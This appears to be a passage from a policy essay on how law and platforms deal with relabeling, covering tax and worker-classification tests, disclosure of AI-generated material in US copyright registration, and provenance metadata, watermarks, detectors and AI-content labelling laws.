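Courts developed the reasoning in *Gregory* into the economic-substance doctrine, and Congress wrote a version of it into the tax code in 2010. When the doctrine applies, a transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way apart from federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than reducing that tax. Some courts had previously required only one of the two. Under the 2010 provision, a taxpayer who relies on the prospect of profit must show that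 the expected pre-tax profit is substantial in relation to the expected tax benefit, so an expected profit of $50,000 would hardly be enough for a scheme that saves $10 million in tax.

The penalty for failing the test is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. The taxpayer cannot avoid the penalty by showing good faith and reasonable cause, for instance with a favourable opinion from a tax lawyer.

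Becker's model, applied as in the Ford case, gives a sense of how much these penalties could deter. Ignoring interest and advisers' fees, with a 20% penalty, a scheme that saves G in tax is profitable on average when (1 − p)G > 0.2pG, which is true if the chance of detection p is below about 83%. With a 40% penalty, the threshold falls to about 71%. Both thresholds are very high, so the penalty is unlikely to deter a taxpayer who cares only about the average gain. It may work better through cautious advisers and companies that fear bad publicity. Direct evidence of deterrence is hard to collect because schemes that lawyers talk clients out of never appear on tax returns. The lower rate for disclosure is probably more useful for rules about AI, since it gives people in doubtful cases a reason to explain what they did.

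The doctrine creates uncertainty for people with unusual but honest transactions. Companies make many choices partly for tax reasons, such as borrowing money instead of issuing shares, and the authorities normally accept them. Under the 2010 provision, courts decide when the doctrine is relevant as if Congress had never enacted the provision. A company that guesses wrong may owe a penalty even if it followed careful legal advice, so it may abandon a worthwhile deal.

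### Drivers who became contractors

A California business that hires an employee must pay payroll taxes, insure the worker against injury and follow rules on minimum wages, hours and breaks. It has none of these obligations to an independent contractor. The courier company Dynamex treated its California drivers as employees until 2004, when it converted them all to contractors after managers concluded that this would save money. Drivers then had to provide their own vehicles and pay for fuel, tolls and insurance. Two of them later sued on behalf of the others, claiming that their work had stayed essentially the same (*Dynamex Operations West, Inc. v. Superior Court*, Supreme Court of California, 2018).

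Since 1989, California courts had usually decided such cases by weighing how much control the hirer kept over the work, along with many other circumstances. At Dynamex, the evidence was mixed. Drivers could generally set their own schedules, choose their routes and work for other delivery companies. But Dynamex found the customers, set the prices and could dismiss a driver on three days' notice, and generally expected drivers to wear its shirts, which they had to buy.

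The court saw two problems with weighing all the factors together. Businesses and workers often could not tell where they stood until a judge ruled, perhaps years later. The long list of factors also let a company split its workforce into categories and adjust small working conditions in each to influence the result. For example, letting drivers choose their own route costs a courier company very little and makes the drivers look more independent.

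For the state's rules on wages and hours, the court therefore adopted the ABC test, which other states already used. A worker is an employee unless the hirer proves all three of the following:

- **A:** the worker is free from the hirer's control, both under the contract and in fact.
- **B:** the work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- **C:** the worker customarily runs an independent trade or business of the same kind.

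The words "in fact" mean that a well-drafted contract is not enough for part A. Part C depends on what the worker actually does, so permission to take other customers does not satisfy it if the worker has no other customers. Part B is the hardest to fake because the nature of a business, like the bicycle frame in the old customs case, is expensive to change. The court explained that a shop that calls in a plumber can easily meet part B, but a bakery that regularly hires people to decorate its cakes cannot. A courier company could meet it for its couriers only by leaving the courier business.

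Under the test, a court must also presume that the worker is an employee until the company proves otherwise. The Supreme Court of California noted that state law had long put the burden of proof on the hirer in several settings. The larger change was to combine that burden with three separate requirements. Under the old test, a company with weak evidence on one factor could make up for it with others, but now failing any one of the three requirements decides the case against it. If the evidence is missing or evenly balanced, the worker wins. The company wrote the contract and has the records, so it has a strong reason to produce the records.

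A magazine could adopt a similar presumption and treat every article as AI-generated until its writer proves otherwise. Such a presumption works well only if honest people can rebut it with little effort. A courier company can easily show what business it is in, but a writer who kept no drafts may be unable to prove that she wrote her own article.

### From labels to exemptions

In 2019 California passed AB 5, which extended the ABC test to most of the state's labour code and to unemployment insurance. Calling a worker a contractor now achieved little, so businesses and professions had good reason to seek exemptions instead. AB 5 returned doctors, lawyers, accountants and other occupations to the older multi-factor test, sometimes with conditions. Many people in these occupations do run their own businesses, so an exemption is not necessarily a sign of abuse.

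Some exemptions created new cutoffs. Freelance writers were exempt only if they made no more than 35 submissions a year to the same publication, which gave editors a reason to drop a regular contributor after the 35th. In 2020 the legislature removed that limit and added more exemptions.

Uber, Lyft, DoorDash and other app companies spent around $200 million on Proposition 22, a California ballot measure that passed in November 2020 with about 59% of the vote. Under it, app-based drivers are contractors if the company does not fix their hours, require them to accept particular jobs or stop them from working for competitors. In return, the companies must provide some benefits, including minimum earnings for time spent on jobs. California's supreme court upheld the measure in 2024.

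A company can meet these conditions by how it designs its app and words its contracts. Part B, the requirement it could not meet without changing its business, no longer applies. Supporters could reasonably argue that the ABC test was too broad for people who value choosing their own hours, and the voters agreed with them. But the route was open only to companies that could afford the campaign, and a small courier firm with the same complaint could hardly have paid for it. In the condition G > c, the campaign was a single large cost that covered every driver and carried no risk of a penalty.

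### Who bears the cost of a test of substance

All three tests made simply renaming something much less useful, but someone still had to decide whether the activity behind the name was real. McFadden's label could not prove what he intended, just as hiring someone to click "approve" on an AI system's decisions would not prove that a person had reviewed them.

The fentanyl class and the ABC test make such judgements easier by adding firmer requirements to an open-ended standard. Kau had recommended a similar mix of rules and standards for the Analogue Act.

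Delay also affects who benefits. More than six years passed between Gregory's sale and the Supreme Court's decision. Dynamex had classified its drivers as contractors for over thirteen years by the time California's highest court chose a test. Even then, the ruling left open how much, if anything, the company owed them.

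## Copyright registration in the United States

An American copyright registration is a short public record of who created a work and what the claimant owns in it. Since March 2023, applicants have had to tell the U.S. Copyright Office when AI generated more than a trivial part of the work, and they cannot claim that part. The form takes a few minutes to fill in, but deciding what counts as AI-generated is harder. It requires a functional test of authorship that courts had barely addressed by mid-2026.

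### What registration is worth

Copyright exists from the moment someone writes or draws an original work, even if the author never registers it. But the owner of an American work generally cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has either registered the work or refused to, and a pending application is not enough. One plaintiff's claim that OpenAI had copied several AI models failed because the plaintiff had no registration certificate, according to internetcases' *Infringement case against OpenAI failed because there was no copyright registration*.

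A certificate also makes a case easier to win. Courts presume that the copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate, including the author's name, are correct, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains. The defendant has to show otherwise. This presumption is automatic only if the owner registers within five years of publication. An owner who registered before the copying began can usually also claim legal fees and statutory damages, normally between $750 and $30,000 per work, without proving a loss. An illustrator whose picture turns up on a stranger's website may have lost only a $200 licence fee, so suing may be worthwhile only if these remedies are available.

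### Why the author has to be human

In 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as its author and stated that an algorithm had created the picture autonomously. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*.

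The court relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that make little sense if the author is a machine. Copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, some rights pass to a widow, widower or children, and applicants must give the author's nationality or domicile. Other courts had reasoned similarly about a monkey's photographs and a wildflower garden. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (The Fashion Law, *A Running List of U.S. Copyright Decisions on AI Works*, 2026).

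The ruling covers few real cases, because Thaler had told the Office that no person contributed anything creative. He later argued that he was the author because he had made and used the machine, but he raised this too late for the court to consider. The court therefore did not decide how much a person must contribute when using AI as a tool, as nearly everyone who uses a chatbot or an image generator does.

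The main authority for those people is the Office's own guidance. The U.S. Copyright Office (2023) compares a prompt to the instructions a customer gives a commissioned artist. If someone asks a chatbot for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, the chatbot determines the rhymes and the words, so that person is not the author. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), which followed more than 10,000 public comments, concluded that prompts alone are unlikely to be enough for authorship, given the technology at the time. It accepted that people can own their creative changes to an output and their creative selection or arrangement of AI-generated pieces. They can also own any of their own work that remains perceptible in the output, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026).

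Editing therefore affects what a writer can claim, although it makes no difference under Amazon's definition. In the case of the drinking water article, the writer can claim the third she rewrote if her changes are creative enough.

### Filling in the form

In June 2023 the Office held a webinar on its new rules, and the transcript, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Application Process for Registration of Works with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (2023), goes through the form with invented examples. One of them is a novelist who revised some AI-generated passages and left others as they were. If the writer of the water article followed that example, she would do this:

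1. On the screen about authors, she ticks "text" and describes her contribution as her own text plus revisions to AI-generated text.
2. On the screen headed "Limitation of Claim", she enters "some text generated by AI" under "Material Excluded". This is the disclaimer.
3. On the same screen, she repeats her own contribution under "New Material Included". The system returns an error if she fills in only one side.
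4. She uploads the complete article, including the passages she has disclaimed.

The applicant doesn't have to mark which sentences the chatbot wrote or list the tools she used. An examiner who needs more information will write to her.

The duty applies only if the AI-generated material is more than de minimis, a legal term for something too small to matter. The Office's test is to imagine that a person had produced the material. If it would then be creative enough for copyright protection on its own, the applicant must disclose it. The webinar's examples apply this test to several kinds of work:

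| What the AI did | What the applicant should do |
|---|---|
| Suggested names, plot points and dialogue for a novel, none of which the author copied into it | Nothing |
| Checked the spelling and made the table of contents for a textbook | Nothing |
| Blurred faces and licence plates in a television episode | Nothing |
| Removed background noise from a recording of Elvis Presley | Nothing |
| Supplied two rhyming lines on six or seven occasions in a children's book | Disclaim the AI-generated text |
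| Drew all the pictures in a chapter book | Disclaim the pictures |
| Recreated the New York skyline for a film | Disclaim the AI-generated material |
| Translated a Japanese memoir into English | Register the Japanese original, since the Office would probably refuse the translation |

The threshold is low enough that a dozen or so lines of verse cross it, but it is hard to locate exactly. When an audience member at the webinar asked for a precise cutoff, Robert Kasunic, who directs registration policy, replied that the Office could not give one in words, pixels or musical notes, and that it expected to learn from the applications it received. The examples also don't cover a writer who asks a chatbot to improve her own rough page.

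Under the guidance, an applicant who is unsure may state that the work contains AI-generated material and leave the examiner to decide whether the applicant needs to disclaim anything. In May 2026, Perlmutter told a Senate subcommittee that the Office planned to publish more guidance on disclaimers later that year (*Testimony of Shira Perlmutter*, 2026).

The Office denies that it treats AI specially. For more than a century it has asked applicants to separate new material from old on its forms, and someone who adds an introduction to a public-domain novel must disclaim the novel. Kasunic described AI-generated content as a fifth category of "unclaimable material", alongside material that is already published, already registered, in the public domain or owned by someone else. This describes the form fairly. But an examiner can easily recognise a public-domain novel or look up an old registration,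 and usually has only the applicant's word that a person wrote a given page.

### Where the line has fallen

In September 2022, Kristina Kashtanova applied to register *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book, without mentioning that the pictures were made with Midjourney, an AI image generator. The US Copyright Office registered the whole book. After Kashtanova announced on social media that the Office had registered AI artwork, the Office asked for details. In February 2023 it decided that Kashtanova had written the text and creatively arranged the words and pictures, but was not the author of the individual pictures, even after hundreds or thousands of prompts. The Office cancelled the certificate and issued a narrower one with the same effective date.

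Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* won the digital art competition at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. To make it, he entered at least 624 prompts into Midjourney, which produced four candidate images for each, then chose one, retouched it in Photoshop and enlarged it. He applied for copyright registration that September, naming himself as sole author and not mentioning AI. The examiner had heard of the picture through the press and asked how he had made it. Allen described his prompts in general terms but refused to provide them.

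The examiner accepted that Allen's retouching added some creative authorship and offered to consider registering the picture if he disclaimed the Midjourney image. Allen declined, so the Office refused the application. It upheld the refusal twice on reconsideration, and Allen sued in September 2024. The government says in its brief that he could probably have registered the picture if he had agreed to a disclaimer. But a disclaimer would have left him with copyright only in the retouching, and the finished picture is nearly identical to Midjourney's output in its figures, lighting and composition.

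Allen argues that the Office holds him to a stricter standard than it holds photographers to, since they own their pictures even when luck plays a large part. He also cites a 1951 decision about engravings, in which the court suggested that an artist whose hand slips at a clap of thunder may adopt the accident as part of the work. The government replies that artists can adopt their own accidents but cannot claim authorship of an image that something else produced. It adds that a photographer's copyright does not cover everything in the frame. In one case, a photographer could not claim copyright in a father carrying his daughter on his back, or in the church behind them.

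The photography comparison has some merit, because the Office does not make photographers disclaim a church they photograph. Its brief suggests that this is because applicants need not disclaim material that is obviously not theirs, whereas nobody could tell from Allen's picture which parts came from Midjourney. That explains why he should have to disclose his use of AI, but it doesn't show that more than 600 rounds of prompting and choosing fall short of authorship, which is what the judge in Colorado has to decide. According to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), both sides had finished their written arguments by May 2026, and the case was still before the court in July. The government argues that even if Allen wins, the judge can only order the Office to reconsider.

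*A Single Piece of American Cheese* is an AI-generated picture that did qualify for registration. Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI image company Invoke, made it by marking part of an image and having the software regenerate only that part, about 35 times. The Office first refused to register the picture, then did so in January 2025 after Invoke explained the process. The registration covers Keirsey's selection, coordination and arrangement of AI-generated material, but not the material itself. His changes counted for more than Allen's 624 prompts because they determined where things went in the picture.

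Copyright in only the selection and arrangement of a text can be thin protection. Elisa Shupe wrote a novel with ChatGPT and, according to her lawyer, adjusted almost every line. In 2024 the Copyright Office registered her selection and arrangement of the text but not the text itself. The Fashion Law notes that this registration probably would not help her against someone who rearranged her sentences.

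In all of these successful applications, the Office could separate a human contribution from the rest. It refused to register Ankit Sahni's *Suryast* because it decided that it could not distinguish his contribution from that of the AI app he used. Sahni had given the app his own photograph of a sunset, a picture of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and a setting for how strongly to apply the style. He sued in May 2026. IP & Media Law Updates points out that it is unclear what he could have disclaimed, since both the photograph and the choice of style were his.

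Kasunic said in the webinar that disclosing AI use leads to refusal only occasionally. Thaler and Sahni disclosed the AI in their applications, and the Office refused both, while Kashtanova did not disclose it and for some months held a certificate for the whole book. The two refusals were unusual cases because Thaler claimed no human authorship at all, and the human and AI contributions to Sahni's image were hard to separate.

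### What an applicant gains by keeping quiet

Suppose a chatbot wrote 60 pages of a 300-page novel. The registration certificate will cover the whole book unless the author discloses this, in which case it will exclude "some text generated by AI". The 60 pages are legally unprotected either way, and Kasunic warned that owners cannot base an infringement claim on undisclosed AI material merely because the certificate survives a challenge. Staying silent still helps the author because other people have to discover the AI use themselves. A publisher buying the rights, or a website that receives a demand for payment, will see a certificate with no exclusion and may never ask for the drafts.

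For a mostly human work, this advantage is small. The usual disclaimer does not identify the AI-generated passages, so someone who wants to copy the novel still cannot tell which 60 pages are unprotected. The temptation is greater for someone in Allen's position, whose claim would almost disappear. The rule is therefore likely to be least reliable for works that contain the most AI-generated material.

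The Office is poorly placed to catch false applications. It receives about half a million applications a year and has around 450 full-time employees, not all of whom examine claims. Kasunic also said in 2023 that the Office was not generally reopening old registrations to check for undisclosed AI. It learned about *Zarya* from Kashtanova's own announcement and about Allen's picture from the news. Neither hid the use of AI from the public, and both applied before the Office had published its guidance, so these cases are weak evidence of deliberate concealment. The Office is much less likely to notice applicants who don't disclose their use of AI anywhere.

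An untruthful application creates risks after registration. The Office can cancel a registration on its own initiative, and a court may decline to enforce a copyright because the application was untruthful, as the law firm Finnegan notes in advising applicants to be honest. Under section 411(b) of the Copyright Act, a defendant in an infringement suit can also challenge the registration. A certificate containing inaccurate information still supports a suit unless the applicant knew the information was inaccurate and the Office would have refused registration if it had known the truth.

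The Supreme Court interpreted the first condition in *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022). Unicolors, a fabric company, had registered 31 designs with one application, which the rules allowed only if it had published them together. But it had reserved some of them for particular customers. After Unicolors sued H&M for copying a design and won, H&M argued that the registration was invalid. The Court held that an applicant who misunderstands the law lacks the necessary knowledge, just like one who gets a fact wrong. But it said judges need not believe every claim of ignorance, and can consider wilful blindness, the applicant's experience with copyright and how complicated the rule is.

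This helps a first-time novelist who has never heard of the disclosure rule. It would do little for a publisher that files hundreds of applications a year, unless the AI-generated material was close to the de minimis line. Kasunic said courts were unlikely to treat a failure to disclose as a knowing inaccuracy if it happened before 16 March 2023, when the guidance took effect. Claims of ignorance should become less believable as the rule becomes better known.

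The second condition is harder to apply to AI. If the author of the 300-page novel had disclosed the chatbot's 60 pages, the Office would probably have registered the book with a disclaimer. The author could therefore argue that disclosure would have led to a narrower certificate rather than a refusal. A defendant could answer that the Office refused Allen's claim because it was too broad as submitted. The judge has to ask the Register for advice on this point. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights* (2026) describes a case about a builder's brochure that began in 2020. The judge did not ask until January 2026 whether the Office would have refused registration had it known that someone else supplied the text, pictures and layout.

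An author whose registration fails still owns the copyright in the human-written pages and may be able to register them correctly. But an infringement lawsuit may fail, and the new registration will usually come too late to recover statutory damages and legal fees for the earlier copying. The Act also sets a fine of up to $2,500 for knowingly misstating a material fact in an application, but only prosecutors can seek it. Even an invalid registration may stay on the public record. Lauriat and Brauneis observe in *Cancelling Copyrights* that courts can cancel invalid patents and trademark registrations but not copyright registrations.

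The chance that relabeling will be detected is close to zero until a dispute begins, and then it rises sharply. A defendant facing a large claim has lawyers to look for weaknesses and a legal right to demand relevant documents. In June 2026 a federal magistrate judge in California ordered Disney, Universal and Warner Bros., which are suing Midjourney for infringement, to produce some data about their own use of AI, according to Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use*. The judge rejected Midjourney's broader requests, and the order is not a ruling on anyone's registrations, but it shows that suing can expose an owner's use of AI to an opponent. An author who expects to sue therefore has good reason to disclose AI use, and much more reason than one who wants the certificate only to impress buyers.

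In reported decisions from 2025 and 2026, no court appears to have invalidated a registration because the applicant concealed AI-generated material. The closest precedent is *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), in which a federal court in New Mexico invalidated the registration of a claimant who knowingly failed to exclude material that another person created. The same reasoning could easily apply to a chatbot's text. The lack of AI cases is weak evidence of how often applicants conceal such material, since few registered works are litigated, and courts may take years to reach the question.

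Owners who failed to disclose AI-generated material can also correct the record before they sue. Under the guidance, they should file a supplementary registration to add the missing disclaimer. This helps people who made an honest mistake, but it also lets others wait to see whether a dispute arises before they correct the record. Waiting is risky for anyone who lied, because the test in section 411(b) is based on what the applicant knew when filing the original application.

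### Registering the human part first

An applicant can also avoid the disclaimer lawfully. Kasunic advised authors to register their own work before they add AI-generated material or use AI to change it. He said this would give them the "cleanest claim in copyright" and remove any need to disclose. Someone who writes a book in Spanish and has AI translate it into English can register the Spanish text. Anyone who copies the translation without permission also infringes the Spanish original, so the author can sue over copies of either. A photographer can likewise register a photograph before altering it with AI, even if the public will see only the altered version.

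Two illustrators might therefore publish similar pictures, each a drawing that AI has substantially reworked, but file different applications. One registers the drawing before running it through the software and leaves the disclaimer blank, so the application looks like that of someone who never used AI. The other uses the software first, then registers the result and has to disclaim the software's additions.

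Ford's vans also passed inspection before Ford converted them, but Ford wanted the lower duty for the van it was going to sell, whereas the illustrator's registration covers only the drawing as it was on Monday. If someone copies only the background that the software added on Tuesday, the illustrator has no claim. The protected material is much the same whether the illustrator registers before or after adding the background, so the Office loses little by recommending this route. But the public loses the notice that the published picture contains material anyone may copy.

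The advice to register the human version first doesn't help everyone. The writer of the water article had no such version because she started from a chatbot's draft. Sahni could have registered his sunset photograph before he gave it to the app. He could then have sued anyone who copied recognisable parts of the photograph from *Suryast*, but he could not have claimed the swirls the app added.

The route also gives authors a reason to finish a draft before opening a chatbot, instead of alternating between their own sentences and the chatbot's, so that they have a text without AI output to register. This may be less convenient, but it leaves a dated copy of what they wrote, which would be useful evidence if anyone later doubted their authorship.

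### Counting the disclaimers

By May 2026 the Office had registered more than 7,000 claims in which the applicant disclaimed AI-generated material, according to Perlmutter. It made 415,780 registrations in fiscal year 2025. If other years were similar, it made about 1.3 million in the 38 months after the guidance took effect, and roughly 0.5 percent of those included such a disclaimer.

The number of these registrations rose steeply over the period covered by that average. By June 2023 the Office had received fewer than 100 claims that it knew to include AI-generated content. In January 2025 it reported that it had registered "hundreds" of such works. If "hundreds" meant fewer than 1,000, the Office registered at least 6,000 more over the next fifteen months or so, a little over 1% of all registrations in that period. More applicants may have been using AI, aware of the rule, or willing to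 admit using AI, but the totals don't show how much each factor contributed.

The Office's count does not show how many applicants concealed their use of AI, because nobody knows how many works needed a disclaimer. Only half of one percent of registrations had one, which looks very low for a period in which AI tools became common. If 0.6% of the 1.3 million registrations needed a disclaimer, the right number would be about 7,900, and nearly nine in ten applicants complied. If 2% needed one, the right number would be about 26,000, and only around a quarter complied.

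General surveys of AI use would not show how many copyright registrants fail to disclose AI-generated material. Authors don't need to include a disclaimer if they used a chatbot only for ideas, spelling or a table of contents, or if they registered the human version first. Many people who generate pictures or text never register anything, and those who know their work is entirely AI-generated have little reason to apply. A better estimate would need a random sample of registered works and reliable evidence of how they were made, such as drafts or chat logs. Researchers have measured under-disclosure in academic journals by comparing authors' declarations with their text, but there seems to be no comparable study of copyright registrations.

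## Watermarks, provenance metadata and detectors

Copyright examiners mostly have to trust the applicant, but software can sometimes supply better evidence for pictures, video and music. An AI tool can attach a signed record to each file it produces or embed a hidden pattern, called a watermark, in the content, and a platform can run a detector on uploads. Signed records and watermarks are machine-readable marks, which software can read to identify a file as made or altered by AI. None of the three methods depends on the publisher's honesty, but all of them miss some AI content and mislabel some human work.

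### Signed metadata

Most signed records follow a standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When a program that follows the standard saves a picture, it does roughly this:

1. It writes a list of statements about the file, such as which program produced it and whether generative AI was involved.
2. It computes a hash of the picture, a number that changes if anyone alters the picture at all.
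3. It signs the statements and the hash with a secret key and attaches a certificate showing who owns the key.

Anyone can later recompute the hash and check the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the owner of that key made those statements about that exact picture. A program that later edits the picture can add its own signed record pointing back to the first, so the file carries a history.

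The signature shows who vouched for the statements, not whether they are true, and a company can vouch in good faith for a record that misleads people. A missing record shows even less, because the picture may come from an ordinary camera, an AI tool that signs nothing, or a website that discarded the metadata on upload. In October 2025 The Washington Post posted an AI-generated video with its C2PA record intact to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real footage, and it put the notice in a description that they had to open.

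### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot or a change of file format. An image watermark is a faint pattern spread over the pixels, and a text watermark is a bias in the choice of words. One well-known method for text uses a secret key to split the vocabulary in half at each step, and nudges the chatbot towards the favoured half. Someone writing without the key will choose words from the favoured half about 50% of the time.

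Text watermarks can be strong evidence about an article but nearly useless for a headline, because a short text is more likely to match the watermark by chance. Suppose 130 words in a 200-word passage come from the favoured half. A person would be expected to use about 100, and would reach 130 by luck less than once in 50,000 passages. In a 20-word caption, the same proportion is 13 words, which a person would reach about 13% of the time.

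A watermark shows that a particular company's generator probably produced at least part of the content, but not how much a person contributed. Failing to find one shows only that this generator left no readable mark, and a detector for one company's watermark generally can't read another's.

A watermark's false-alarm rate can be very low because the designer chooses how strong a match to require. Missed content is a bigger problem, particularly when someone is trying to avoid detection. In *UnMarker* (2025), Kassis and Hengartner's attack on several image watermarks cut the best detection rate among the sturdiest designs to 43%. Researchers have also placed some watermarks on content that the matching generator never produced, so even a clear match is not conclusive if someone had a motive to forge the watermark.

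### Detectors

A detector can examine content that never carried a mark, so it needs no cooperation from the toolmaker. It is usually a model trained on many human-made and AI-made examples to estimate which group a new item resembles. But it produces only a probability, and an accused author has no underlying record to inspect or dispute.

A detector's positive results are less reliable when AI content is rare. Suppose a magazine receives 1,000 articles, of which 20 are AI-generated, and uses a detector that classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It will flag 16 of the AI articles and 196 of the human ones, so more than nine in ten flagged articles will be human-written.

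That accuracy is a fair picture of the text detectors of 2023, many of which scored below 80% in tests. They did much worse on some people's writing. Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers that year, and on average the detectors classed 61% of the essays as AI-generated. Newer tools are much better. Jabarian and Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that the best commercial detector they tested had error rates close to zero on both human and AI text. An author accused on the basis of a detector's result in 2026 therefore has a weaker case that detectors in general are unreliable than one accused in 2023, although it still matters which detector the accuser used and whether its makers tested it on similar writing.

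### Meta's "Made with AI" label

Meta was an early example of a company treating a mark in a file as proof that an image was made with AI. In May 2024 it began labeling posts across its platforms "Made with AI", according to its own Partnership on AI case study, *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*. It identified AI images partly by "industry standard" signals in the files.

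Photographers soon found the label on real photographs. The Jerusalem Post reported that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, was among those who complained, and that he suspected Adobe's software had caused it. The photography site PetaPixel tested Photoshop's generative fill tool, which replaces part of a picture with AI-generated pixels. Correcting even a "tiny speck" triggered the label, according to Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers*.

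The signals were accurate, since AI had altered those files. The mistake was to label them "Made with AI", which most readers would take to mean that the scene never happened. The label also depended more on the tool than on the result. A photographer who removed the same speck with a conventional retouching brush could have produced a picture that looked identical but carried no AI signal.

On 1 July 2024 Meta changed its "Made with AI" label to "AI info", which users could click for an explanation. It conceded that the old label hadn't always matched "people's expectations" or provided enough context. PetaPixel's *Instagram Changes ‘Made with AI’ Label to ‘AI Info’ After Widespread Backlash* (2024) objected that the new label would still seem to "punish" photographers for using Photoshop. That September Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, but kept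 it in plain view for content that AI had generated.

The changes protected photographers, but viewers learn less from "AI info" than they did from the original label when that label was accurate, because the new one fits both a retouched portrait and an invented riot. Meta's platforms have also continued to miss AI content. Facebook and Instagram were among the seven platforms that gave viewers no warning in The Washington Post's test. The same month, the publication Indicator reported that only about 30% of the 516 AI-generated posts it had put on several large platforms, including Instagram, received a label.

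### Who has to mark, and who may not remove a mark

Companies added most of these marks voluntarily, but the European Union, China and California have since made marking a legal requirement. Their laws place the duty on different people, and differ even more in how they treat a mark after the file leaves the generator.

Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a generative AI system must mark its audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way. Anyone who uses the system to publish a deepfake, or certain text on matters of public interest, must add a visible label. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, though systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The marking duty does not cover "standard editing", the Act's term for minor corrections, so removing a speck in Photoshop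 might be treated differently today.

The Commission published the final Code in June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. On 20 July the Commission added guidelines, which are also not binding (Akin, *Guidelines on Transparency Obligations Under the EU AI Act*, 2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

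The Act requires marking to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) reports that no single technique currently meets all four requirements, so the Code calls for providers to combine several. Metadata can hold a detailed history but is easily lost, while a watermark lasts longer and holds very little. If metadata survived publication 30% of the time and a watermark 80% of the time, and the two failed independently, at least one would survive in 86% of cases. Combining marks doesn't help with Meta's problem, though, because a photograph that gets two marks from a trivial edit is no more artificial than one that gets a single mark. Garina adds that forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI in unmarked content, is not yet considered reliable enough.

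Article 50 contains no general ban on removing a mark. Under the draft guidelines that Garina describes, a platform that only hosts other people's content is generally not responsible for labelling it, though the very largest platforms have separate duties under the Digital Services Act. The Code encourages platforms to preserve labels. Most of a European provider's pictures could therefore circulate unmarked even if the provider marked every one correctly.

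China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, follow the file further. Providers must put a hidden label in the metadata, and in many cases a visible or audible one on the content. A platform that distributes the content must then check it and tell users which of three situations applies:

- The metadata contains a hidden label, and the platform says that the content is AI-generated.
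- There is no hidden label, but the uploader declares AI use, and the platform says that the content may be AI-generated.
- There is neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, and says that it suspects the content is AI-generated.

This ranks the evidence sensibly, and the wording of the notice gives the public some idea of how sure the platform is. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply tools for doing so. The ban on forgery covers reverse relabeling, such as marking a genuine video as AI-generated to discredit it. But a user can lawfully get a file without a visible label by asking the provider, which may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labelling and it keeps a log for at least six months. The log records who received the unlabelled file, which would be useful evidence in a dispute.

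California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not cover the chatbot's article about drinking water. Providers whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users must embed a hidden disclosure that is hard to remove, let users add a visible one, and offer the public a free tool for checking whether their system made a file. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A 2025 amendment postponed the Act's start from January 2026 to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty began.

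To address lost metadata, the same amendment requires large online platforms in California to look for standard provenance records from 1 January 2027, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove the records. From 2028, camera makers must give new devices a way to embed such a record.

A missing mark would be better evidence of relabeling if the main platforms stopped discarding marks by accident. At the moment, an AI picture on a news site may lack metadata because someone removed it deliberately or because a routine upload stripped it, and nobody can tell which. Removing a mark is also harder to excuse than failing to disclose AI use, because someone who ran a removal tool usually can't plausibly claim to have misread a form.

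There is little enforcement to judge these laws by. In February 2026 China's internet regulator announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. Neither the European nor the Californian duty appears to have led to a published fine by early December 2026. Both had begun four months earlier, and Europe's grace period had ended only days before. The Chinese figure shows that the regulator is active but, like the count of copyright disclaimers, it does not measure how many labels are missing.

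### Detecting AI music and asking about it

Music streaming allows a more direct comparison between detection and self-declaration. The French service Deezer has run its own detector on incoming tracks since early 2025. In June 2025 it began labelling the tracks it identifies as fully AI-generated, and it keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists.

In August 2025, Deezer was identifying nearly 30,000 AI-generated tracks a day, about 20% of uploads, according to Michigan Public (2025). By April 2026 it was identifying nearly 75,000 a day, or 44%, according to Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026). In October the figure was nearly 90,000, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. But fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1–3% of listening on the service, according to Deezer's Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users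 filter content*.

Much of that listening isn't done by people. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, typically bots playing a song to collect royalties. The figure for the whole catalogue was 8%, according to Music Business Worldwide's *60,000 AI tracks hit Deezer daily*. If AI tracks also made up 1–3% of streams in 2025, they accounted for between a tenth and a third of all the fraud, so most fraudulent streams were of other music. A label doesn't stop bots. Deezer deals with them by refusing to pay for the fake streams, and the label mainly affects creators who want human listeners.

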